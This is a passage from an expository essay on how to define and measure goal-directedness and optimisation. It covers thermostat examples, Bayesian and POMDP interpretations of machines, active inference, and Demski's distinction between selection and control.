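For example, suppose a sheep can be in either of two fields, and each day it stays or crosses to the other. It has four policies: always stay, always cross, go to the left field and remain there, or go to the right field and remain there. If each field has a random reward, one field is better, and the best policy is to go there and remain. Each of the two policies that settle in one field therefore has probability 1/2 under random rewards, compared with 1/4 if the policy is chosen at random, so G = 2. The other two are never best, so G = 0. But if rewards can also depend on the move itself, "always cross" is best when crossing is rewarded enough, so its G is no longer 0.

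In larger environments, Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If p is the classifier's probability that a policy came from a random reward, then G = p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives G = 4. They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because a policy that does well on these has to look further ahead.

In small random environments, the most useful clue was that reward-based policies less often took actions that left the state unchanged. The classifiers there could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. Tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either all the tokens (pieces of text) in each sequence, as an analogy to ordinary rewards, or one random token, as an analogy to sparse rewards. A classifier that used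 the model's internal activations could tell the two fine-tuned versions apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the amount of feedback in training leaves a detectable trace, but only the analogy links that trace to having a goal.

Xu and Rivera compare their measure with Kosoy's, which is high when there is a goal much simpler than any policy that achieves it as well as the system does. AlphaGo's policy network would plausibly score highly, because the goal of winning at go is much simpler to describe than a policy that plays as well as the network. However, Kosoy's measure is impractical to calculate because it requires a search over all utility functions.

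All these measures can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of interest. A weak chess player who is trying hard may make the same moves as a strong one who isn't. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities. It estimates those capabilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best performance they would allow in a task that combines them. Most of the models tested performed worse than this, so they were not fully goal-directed by this definition.

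### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a perfect prediction can leave the goal undetermined, because a different goal with different beliefs may predict the same actions. For example, we could attribute the planning thermostat's goal and beliefs to the simple thermostat, so that it wants the room at 1 or 2 and believes that the heater warms the room. Suppose instead that it wants the room at 0 and wrongly believes that the heater cools the room. At 0 and 1 it switches the heater on, expecting the next temperature to be 0. At 2 it expects neither setting to bring the room to 0 in one step, so it switches the heater off to save fuel. Both accounts predict the same action for every reading.

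MEG would favour the first account only because it calculates expected utility from the environment's true rules, which amounts to assuming that the system's beliefs are correct.

Behaviour may also fail to distinguish a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables S screens off a system's decisions from its target T, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For example, if the heater affects the owner's comfort only through the room's temperature, the thermostat scores at least as highly for pursuing a temperature as for pursuing comfort. The theorem helps in looking for long-term goals, because a system that pursues an outcome next week must also appear to pursue the events tomorrow through which it affects that outcome. But it also means that a high score for temperature doesn't show that temperature is the system's ultimate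 goal.

It is also hard to decide how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that one more condition can be added to any description of a goal, and that there is no general way to choose between the resulting descriptions. An experimenter could swap the cheese for bread, but would then have to ask whether the mouse wanted bread now or just some food eventually. They also point out that these measures usually treat other agents as part of the environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one that moves away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and a measure that ignores the rival can't represent the bluff.

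Experiments can reduce this uncertainty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and adapts perfectly to each new environment. The simple thermostat fails the last condition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments.

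The observer also has to choose which variables a goal can refer to. If goals can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG. For example, a heater switch stuck at "on" would get the maximum score for the goal of being on. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal, but they warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the system really pursues.

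Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score measures how well a formal model fits a system. They are right if "objective" means independent of any choice of model, and Orseau and colleagues would agree. But two observers who use the same hypotheses, weights and data will calculate the same score, so depending on a model doesn't make the result arbitrary.

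### What a good fit shows about internal structure

The simple thermostat, the planning thermostat and the look-up table follow the same policy in the original room, so they have the same probability of being an agent and the same MEG. We therefore can't tell which of them is inside the casing from how well an agent model fits the behaviour.

An agent model may predict a system well even though its goal doesn't match anything inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for something yellow and so finds cheese. A model in which the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour well wherever cheese is the only yellow thing. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks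 can implement the same goal in many different ways, although they acknowledge that the problem may have been the classifiers.

Looking inside a system can still help explain its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids that it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't affect its success, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. However, when they added a key that opened nothing, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

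Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed map. The map predicted moves better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and its goal, but allowing more positions also makes a move more likely to count as optimal by chance.

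## Reading beliefs and goals into a system's internal states

Arghal and colleagues judged their reconstructed map of the grid by how many of the model's moves were optimal on it, which is still a test of prediction. Interpretation maps use a different kind of evidence. The observer already knows how a system's internal state changes with each input, and asks whether those changes make sense as changes of belief. Predictive success justifies Dennett's intentional stance, whereas an interpretation map has to be consistent with the system's dynamics. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* acknowledges that knowing those dynamics is a strong assumption, but the assumption holds for the simple thermostat.

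### Beliefs that follow Bayes' theorem

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with a machine that has internal states, inputs and an update rule, which may involve chance. To interpret it, an observer adds:

- a set H of hidden states, which are possible states of an outside world;
- a model, which gives the probability of each next hidden state and input, given the current hidden state;
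- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each machine state x a belief ψ(x), meaning a probability distribution over H.

Together, the belief ψ(x) and the model give a probability Pₓ(h′, s) that the next hidden state is h′ and the next input is s. Adding these up over every h′ gives Pₓ(s), the probability of the input alone. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from x to x′,

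Pₓ(h′, s) = Pₓ(s) · ψ(x′)(h′) for every h′.

Dividing both sides by Pₓ(s) gives Bayes' theorem. The belief assigned to the new state must be the one a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief after receiving s.

For example, one of their machines stores only the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. Suppose the model is a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and that state 0 means the two are equally likely. Each head should multiply the odds in favour of the 75% coin by 3, and each tail should divide them by 3, so we can assign odds of 3ᵏ to 1 to state k. State 2 then means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Another head should raise the odds to 27 to 1, and it does move the counter to state 3, which is assigned those odds. The machine stores no probabilities, but its states change as if they represented probabilities.

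The same counter fits a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The odds for state k are 9ᵏ to 1, so state 2 means 81 to 1. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct, but they leave open whether its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history could. They call a machine together with a chosen interpretation a reasoner.

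If the model assigns an input zero probability, both sides of the equation are zero and the next belief can be anything. Virgo and colleagues call such inputs subjectively impossible, and compare this freedom to the rule in logic that any statement follows from a contradiction. These inputs may still arrive, since the model may be wrong.

### Adding actions and a goal

A reasoner has beliefs but no goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds one by using a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This consists of a set H of hidden states, a set A of actions, a set S of sensor values, and two functions:

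- κ(h′, s | h, a), the probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and sensor value s;
- R(h, a), the reward for taking action a in hidden state h.

The task is to choose actions that maximise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A decision-maker who can't see the hidden state has to act on a belief b about it. After action a and sensor value s, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief

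b′(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) · b(h) / P(s | b, a),

where P(s | b, a) is the probability of s before it arrived. An optimal policy π* assigns to each belief an action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted later reward.

Now take a Moore machine with readout function r. The machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP if the beliefs ψ(x) update as above when the machine's output is the action, and if

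r(x) = π*(ψ(x)) for every state x.

Under this definition, an agent is a system together with such an interpretation. The machine never receives the reward, and neither the reward nor the hidden states need to exist physically.

To show that such machines exist, the paper builds one from a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of the first of two hidden states. It outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Unlike the thermostat below, this machine can be interpreted as uncertain about the hidden state.

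### The thermostat as a POMDP solution

Let the hidden state be the room's temperature and κ follow the room's actual rule. Each stored reading maps to certainty about that temperature. The reward is 1 at temperatures 1 and 2 and 0 at temperature 0, and each step of heating subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

The beliefs update correctly. With a stored reading of 0, the heater is on and the model predicts a reading of 1. When that reading arrives, the thermostat stores 1, which means certainty that the temperature is 1. In the same way, a stored reading of 1 leads to 2, and a stored reading of 2 leads to 1. The model gives all other readings zero probability, so the consistency equation does not restrict what happens after any of them.

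The table compares the two actions for γ = 0.9. Each value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of following the thermostat's rule from the next temperature. Starting at 2, for example, the rewards are 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and so on, which gives a discounted total of 9.53.

| Believed temperature | Value of "on" | Value of "off" | Thermostat's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.43 | 7.58 | on |
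| 1 | 9.47 | 8.58 | on |
| 2 | 9.47 | 9.53 | off |

The thermostat's action has the higher value in every row. A policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it in any state, so the thermostat and this interpretation together count as an agent. The penalty for heating matters because without it, "on" would be as good as "off" at 2. The result holds for any γ above about 0.1. Below that, future warmth doesn't outweigh the penalty for heating a room at 0.

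The opposite account, in which the thermostat wants the room at 0 and believes that the heater cools it, also meets the definition. Let the reward be 1 only at temperature 0, with the same cost of 0.1, and let γ = 0.2. At 0, "on" is worth 1.125 and "off" 1.025; at 1, they are worth 0.125 and 0; at 2, −0.075 and 0. The thermostat's actions are therefore optimal for this goal too. The original interpretation also holds at γ = 0.2, so an observer who knows every internal state and the discount factor still can't tell whether the thermostat wants the room warm or cold.

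A constant reward, like the reward of zero that Abel and colleagues mention, makes every action optimal. A thermostat that heats the room only when it is already at 2 would then satisfy the definition just as well.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

The definition doesn't refer to the actual environment. If someone wires the thermostat to a cooler, its internal dynamics stay the same, so the original interpretation is still consistent. At a reading of 1, the thermostat switches on and the model predicts a reading of 2, but the next reading is 0. The thermostat then has a correct belief about the temperature, but the model predicts that the next reading will be 1. This prediction fails at every later step, and the model doesn't change. The actions are still optimal according to the model.

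Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow a system's model to differ from its actual environment, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are wrong. But researchers using the free energy principle have usually derived the model from the system's actual surroundings, so the two can't differ. Keeping them separate seems better for describing agents, since people have false beliefs too.

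A more elaborate thermostat could detect the change in wiring. As Levine notes, an agent that is unsure how the world works can treat the unknown rule as part of the hidden state. The thermostat could then assign a probability to "heater" and to "cooler" and revise both as readings arrive. The simple thermostat can't do this because its state records only the last reading.

### Which systems admit an interpretation

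McGregor and colleagues work from behaviour alone. They use the term "teleo-environment" for an environment with a success signal, which represents both what a system supposedly believes and what it is supposedly trying to do. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to any system whose policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once.

Every system qualifies, because every policy is optimal when success is certain whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask which policies are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, so that the goal and beliefs are enough to determine the behaviour. They prove that these are exactly the deterministic policies.

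In one direction, the proof relies on a random policy being a mixture of deterministic ones. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so if it is optimal, the policies it mixes must be optimal too, and it isn't uniquely optimal. In the other direction, any deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in a teleo-environment where the first departure from it permanently removes all chance of success. For the thermostat, this amounts to believing that switching the heater off at 1 even once will make it fail forever.

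McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for attempts to identify agents from their behaviour, including the method of Orseau and colleagues. That method is less vulnerable than it might seem because it gives less weight to complicated goals. The goal "do exactly what this policy does" takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, so it has little advantage over a mechanical description. But the theorem shows that being optimal for some goal can't be the test of whether a system is an agent.

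They also prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update isn't always the usual Bayesian one. Suppose a player wants at least one success and has a 90% chance of success on the first step, but doesn't find out the result. If the first step succeeded, only action A can bring another success, and if it failed, only action B can bring a first one. Choosing A gives a 0.9 probability of at least one success, while choosing B gives a probability of 1.

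An ordinary Bayesian would say that A is 90% likely to work, but the optimal player acts as if B were certain to work, because the case where A works no longer matters. The observer therefore updates the attributed belief as if success hasn't happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The observer can restore ordinary updating by attributing a slightly different environment, in which success can happen only once. Either way, the attributed belief depends partly on the goal, so we shouldn't treat it as the system's best estimate of the facts.

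### Utility maximisers and active predictors

POMDP interpretations belong to a tradition from economics in which agents maximise expected utility. Levine compares this with a tradition from neuroscience that treats agents as active predictors. Both start with a world model that gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state and the effects of each action.

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
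|---|---|---|
| Belief after an observation | The exact Bayesian posterior | The closest available approximation to it |
| Goal | A utility for each possible course of events | A probability distribution over observations |
| Choice of policy | Highest expected utility | Lowest expected free energy |

The classic argument for the first view is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. It has four conditions: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences don't form cycles, small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals, and mixing both lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which one it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and its utilities are unique except for their scale and zero point. The results of McGregor and colleagues are much less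 definite, because the teleo-environments for a single policy can be very different from each other. But von Neumann and Morgenstern take the agent's preferences as given, whereas McGregor and colleagues have to infer preferences and beliefs together from its behaviour.

The active predictor can hold only beliefs from some limited family, since calculating the exact posterior may be too expensive. For an observation x, it picks the belief q that minimises the variational free energy

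F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log P(x).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The last term, the surprise of the observation, doesn't depend on q, so minimising F brings q as close as possible to the posterior. If the family contains every distribution, the q that minimises F is the exact Bayesian belief.

The predictor's goal is a distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. An animal whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C would find a lower temperature surprising and act to prevent it. To choose a policy, the predictor minimises

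Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(hₜ; xₜ).

The first sum is the expected surprise of its future observations, as measured by g. The second is the information it expects those observations to give about the hidden states.

Suppose g gives probability 0.02 to a thermostat reading of 0 and 0.49 to each of the readings 1 and 2. In natural logarithms, the surprise is 3.91 for a reading of 0 and 0.71 for either of the others. Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising a utility that is 3.2 higher for 1 and 2 than for 0. To include the cost of heating, g would also have to cover the heater setting. The information term is zero because the thermostat's model leaves no uncertainty about the next temperature.

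The information term matters when the agent is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, nothing depends on how it landed, and g gives equal probability to seeing heads, tails or only the cup. A utility maximiser with utility log g has no reason to lift the cup, because all three observations have the same utility. An active predictor lifts it, because doing so provides log 2 of information. Utility maximisers seek information only when they can use it.

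Levine mentions an old objection to the second view, that an agent trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. This would follow if g were whatever the agent expected to observe. The usual answer is that g represents what the agent would like to observe, and that the agent also values information. This answer seems adequate, but then minimising surprise doesn't explain where the goal comes from. The observer has to supply g, just as they would a reward in a POMDP.

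### Is interpretation too easy?

Ruling out constant rewards wouldn't make the 2022 definition much stricter, because any deterministic Moore machine would still satisfy it under some interpretation. We can let the hidden states be copies of the machine's own states, with inputs that arrive at random and change the hidden state exactly as they change the machine. We then interpret each machine state as certainty that the hidden state is its copy, and set the reward to 1 for the action the machine takes in that state and 0 for any other. The beliefs update correctly and every action is uniquely optimal. The thermostat's room qualifies when we describe it as a Moore machine, and so would a rock if we described its motion in discrete steps.

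McGregor and colleagues can reply that they want to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that true agency requires, and that they never meant to separate agents from everything else. That aim is reasonable, but it means the existence of an interpretation can't be a criterion of agency.

A more useful reply is that particular interpretations can fail. Suppose the thermostat's memory jams at 2. The thermostat switches the heater off, and the model predicts that the temperature will be 1. When the sensor reads 1, the memory still holds 2, which under the interpretation map means certainty that the temperature is 2. Bayes' theorem requires certainty that it is 1, so the map is inconsistent. Virgo and colleagues point out that the consistency of a given interpretation is an empirical question, since an experimenter can measure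 how a machine updates. An experimenter can therefore test whether a thermostat's memory tracks the temperature, but not whether the thermostat has some beliefs or other.

In their later work on embodied regulators, Virgo and colleagues also accept that the model an observer attributes to a system may be trivial. They hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns in the system's dynamics that make it possible are real.

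This approach has no way to rank interpretations. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limits on an agent's memory and reasoning. An observer could prefer simple interpretations, which would count against the one built from copies of the machine's states because it contains the machine's entire rule. But consistency would then no longer be the only test, and the observer would be weighing descriptions much as Orseau and colleagues do.

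Consistency also doesn't distinguish the simple thermostat from the look-up table. The table's state is the sequence of readings so far, and we can map every sequence to certainty about its last reading. These beliefs update correctly and the table acts as the thermostat does, so the same interpretation fits both devices. McGregor and colleagues also note that someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't represent this difference, because an attributed belief describes how a system acts, not how it reasons.

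### Exact updating and optimal action

The definition is also too strict in some ways. The consistency equation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose a thermostat's memory has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up in each wrong state, whatever the input. Let s be an input that has nonzero probability under the model in state x. Every state can now follow x, so every state must have the same belief, the posterior after s. An optimal policy assigns one action to each belief, so the thermostat would have to give the same output in every state. It doesn't, so it no longer has any interpretation as a solution to a POMDP, although an observer would notice no difference.

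Deterministic machines have a similar problem. A real counter has a maximum, say 100. When the counter is at 100, another head should raise the odds from 3¹⁰⁰ to 3¹⁰¹, but the counter stays at 100. This makes the interpretation with the 75% and 25% coins inconsistent, although the error in the probability is less than one part in 10⁴⁷. The definition needs some tolerance for errors, and the active predictor's approximate beliefs suggest one way to provide it. Virgo and colleagues expect that consistency equations also exist for approximate updating, but don't know whether the free energy principle can take this form.

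Requiring actions to be optimal makes mistakes hard to interpret. If a chess player overlooks a winning move, the observer has to attribute a different goal or false beliefs about the game that would make the chosen move optimal. McGregor and colleagues instead compare a policy only with others that have the same limitations. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Any fixed rule fails, because the driver either leaves at the first exit or misses both. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the uniquely best policy for a driver without memory, even though it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

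This allows an observer to attribute a sensible goal to a limited agent, but for some limitations, including the driver's, the attributed beliefs no longer update consistently from one step to the next. The observer also has to decide which limitations to allow for. If these leave only the system's own policy in the comparison, that policy is optimal for every goal.

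## Selection and control

An observer who judges the driver without memory has to decide which other drivers to compare them with. Any measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards a goal needs a similar comparison. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, compares the outcome a system achieves with all the outcomes that were possible. If p is the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, the system's optimisation power in bits is

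−log₂ p.

For example, the second-best of eight outcomes gives p = 2/8, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome gives 19.9 bits, and each further bit halves p. If some outcomes are more likely than others, p is the probability of getting an outcome at least this good without any optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls the probabilities of outcomes without optimisation the default distribution.

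Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser, because the outcome would be so surprising without one. A comment under his post shows that this inference can fail. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Two ways to hit a small target

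Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that this measure lumps together two very different kinds of optimisation. (His "selection" has little to do with selection theorems, which are results about the internal structure a system needs in order to perform well.)

His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result. It can construct any option in the search space and get direct feedback on it. Trying one option doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final output matters.

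His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and actuators, and it flies exactly one path. Each adjustment affects the result and which adjustments are possible later, and by the time the missile has full feedback on its path, it is too late to choose another. *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates the contrast with an imaginary device that can teleport you to any point in space and back. With it, you could find the missile's target by visiting places until one was right, which would be selection.

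### Why control needs a baseline

A program that scores eight designs and outputs the second-best has 2 bits of optimisation power. The options and scores are explicit, so anyone can count the designs that score at least as well as the output.

With a missile, we have nothing similar to count. The target is small only compared with all the places the missile could have landed, so we have to decide which other flights were possible and how likely each was. The same problem arises with the thermostat. Say it succeeds if the room, starting at 0, is at 1 or 2 after each of four steps. It does succeed, but its score depends on what would have controlled the heater instead.

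| Baseline | Chance of success | Thermostat's optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss sets the heater at each step | 3/16 | 2.4 bits |
| The heater stays on | 1 | 0 bits |
| The heater stays off | 0 | infinite |

Only three of the sixteen sequences of settings succeed, which gives the figure for the coin. None of the baselines is obviously correct. The observer also has to supply the goal, because a controller doesn't have to represent one.

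A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes finding the default distribution as "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so if the default distribution is realistic, the number of bits partly measures the surroundings, but if it ignores the surroundings, the measure does not count the optimisation needed to overcome them.

Demski calls the situation for selection "fairly objective". It isn't fully objective because a search rarely tests every option it could construct, so the score depends on whether we count all of them or only the ones it tried. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that uses utilities without depending on their arbitrary scale or on how bad the worst outcome is, but doesn't find one.

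### Bottle caps, plants and chess programs

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against defining optimisation by comparison with a baseline in which the system does not exist or its parts have been randomly scrambled. Under such a definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal does better than it would in the baseline. A bottle cap would then count as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, because more water would escape without it, but the cap isn't optimising anything. Similarly, a person would earn less money without their liver, yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is trying to get rich.

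Filan later pointed out, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the definition can also miss real optimisers. Suppose a neighbour would have worked the heater by hand if the thermostat had been missing. The room is then no warmer than it would have been without the thermostat, even though the thermostat is keeping it warm.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that prompted Demski's post, uses the bottle cap to argue for a definition based on internal structure. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This excludes bottle caps, but Demski objects that it also excludes some powerful controllers. He compares five cases:

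- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. It may do its job very well, but only in one predictable way.
- A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. Real thermostats store a target temperature, though a similar device might not represent its target in any one place.
- A plant resembles a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated goals in complicated environments, with no apparent representation of a target.
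- A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, but it probably steers by explicit formulas and not by search. Demski says he isn't sure how real missiles work.
- A chess program has to play each game well, and every move counts, so it is a controller. It also considers a huge number of moves and evaluates each one, so it contains a selection process.

The chess program is an optimiser by the 2019 paper's definition, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like earlier in the list. He suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a much higher one. Such a measure may be hard to define. One commenter replies that a bottle cap is arguably a controller too, because it pushes back harder as the pressure inside the bottle rises, until it breaks.

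### Four possible criteria

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction precise, including by the quality of feedback. An ideal selection process can evaluate any option perfectly, while a controller learns the full result of its choices only when it can no longer change them. Selection and control seem to lie on one scale. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a system can check them all and output the best. If evaluation takes impossibly many resources, the system has to commit to one option without evaluating it first, which is pure control.

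The quality of feedback doesn't distinguish selection from control, because many selection processes have poor feedback. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, estimates the effect of each change from a small sample of data. A chess program can't play out every continuation, so it relies on approximate scores. And a thermostat is still a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

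Whether one choice affects the next distinguishes some cases of control from selection, but not all. A missile that turns left gives up some of the paths to its right, whereas a search can go back to any option at any time. In the multi-armed bandit problem, however, a gambler faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, and no pull changes the odds of a later one. Demski still considers this a control problem because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull.

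For instance, suppose one machine pays £1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the gambler has 100 pulls. If the gambler only needs to judge which machine is better at the end, it makes sense to test each one 50 times, which wins £50 on average. A gambler who cares about the money should switch to the better-looking machine sooner, since 100 pulls on the better machine would win £60 on average.

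Demski draws a different criterion from the bandit problem, and considers it the best of those he tries. Selection is "offline", meaning that only the end result matters, while control is "online", meaning that every result along the way matters. A programmer can let a neural network perform terribly for a million training steps if it is good at the end, but would not run the same training on a live website. Demski's counterexample is natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection even though it has no final output and organisms live or die at every stage.

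This is a counterexample only if natural selection counts as selection, as simulated annealing does. Two people who replied to Demski doubt that it does. One notes that evolution gets very imperfect feedback, can't return to earlier states and can't reach most possible organisms. Demski describes these as features of control. If we classify evolution as control, or as a mixture of the two, it doesn't contradict the offline criterion.

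The remaining possibility is that selection is an internal property and control an external one. A selection process is defined by generating and evaluating options internally, whereas calling something a controller describes how effective it is, whatever is inside. However, researchers also judge a training algorithm from outside, by how well the finished network handles new data, and analyse a controller from inside, by looking for its beliefs and plans. Selection and control would then be two kinds of analysis, and both could apply to the same object.

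This last reading fits the chess program well, and a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* endorsed it in a reply. But it no longer sorts systems into two classes. Demski does not offer a final formal criterion. He describes the distinction as a pair of conceptual clusters and says he is probably still somewhat confused about it. The broader category has no agreed definition either, according to *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group that counts finding one among its core problems.

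### Predicted and actual outcomes

Demski also compares the distinction to the one between a map and the territory it describes. This can be made exact for a system that chooses by searching a model. Let k be the system's choice operator, let f be its model, which gives a predicted value for each action, and let t give the true values. The system applies k to its model, so it takes the action k(f). As a selection process, we judge it by

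f(k(f)),

the value of the chosen action according to the model. As a controller, we judge it by

t(k(f)),

the value that the same action really has.

Suppose there are three actions and k is argmax.

| Action | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 |
| b | 8 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 6 |

The system uses argmax and chooses b. In the model, b is the best of the three actions, so the optimisation power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the highest possible score for selection here. In the world, all three actions are at least as good as b, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0, the lowest possible score for control. An operator that always returned c would score 0 in the model and 1.58 bits in the world.

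In the example, the system has all three predictions, so it could work out the first score itself. To work out the second, an observer needs a counterfactual baseline, which here means the true values of a and c, the options the system never tried. Someone who only watches what happens sees a result of 1 and can't tell whether it was the best available or the worst.

One commenter on Demski's post proposed that any system that searches internally also optimises something externally. Another replied that a search with a bad world model may not optimise anything in its environment, as action b illustrates. The first commenter answered that the search still reliably pushes the computer's own memory towards a certain result. This defends the claim only by moving the boundary so that the computer counts as part of what it optimises.

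A gap between f and t can come from the goal itself as well as from ordinary ignorance. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026) describes people who let their wishes affect their predictions, though it doesn't discuss selection and control. Someone may refuse to imagine a future because it lacks something they are attached to, or dismiss it as improbable because it is unpleasant, and then be unprepared when it happens. The post recommends simulating the future without bias, including the parts one would hate, and using preferences only to choose the next action.

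In the example, wishful thinking might explain b's predicted value of 8. If the person corrected all three predictions, they would choose c. The predicted value of their choice would fall from 8 to 6, while its actual value would rise from 1 to 6. The search would look less successful if judged by its own predictions. The post relies mostly on personal experience with people, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is, but the logic applies to any system whose goal can influence its model.

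### Searching the map or the territory

Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) argues that Demski's distinction is usually best understood in terms of where the options are. A route planner searches a map, while a thermostat works directly on the world.

In his example, the task is to search a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. Someone with a balance scale can take the rocks one at a time, discard any that outweigh the reference, and keep the heaviest of the others so far. Alternatively, they can weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the numbers. The spreadsheet version searches a map of the rocks instead of the rocks themselves.

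The map takes work to make, but it is reusable. Once the masses are in the spreadsheet, someone can also use them to answer other questions, such as which rocks add up to a certain weight. Someone can even make the map before knowing the question. But it also adds new sources of error. Suppose the reference weighs 8 kg and the rocks weigh 3, 7 and 9 kg. With the balance scale, the procedure picks the 7 kg rock. If the spreadsheet lists the 9 kg rock as 7.5 kg, the same procedure picks that rock, which is too heavy. This is another case where f(k(f)) looks good and t(k(f)) doesn't.

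Wentworth defends his version mainly by arguing that "counterfactuals always live in a model". Evolution, for instance, produces only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences. The full space it seems to search exists in a biologist's description. If Wentworth is right, selection doesn't have the more objective measure that Demski claims for it, except where the system itself contains the list of options.

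The two distinctions differ, so it seems better to ask separately whether a system compares several options or commits to one, and whether it does so in a model or in the world. The person with the balance scale, for example, tries explicit options and keeps the best, which is selection by Demski's description, but does so in the world. Wentworth himself lists evolution among Demski's selectors, while noting that it does not search the whole space.

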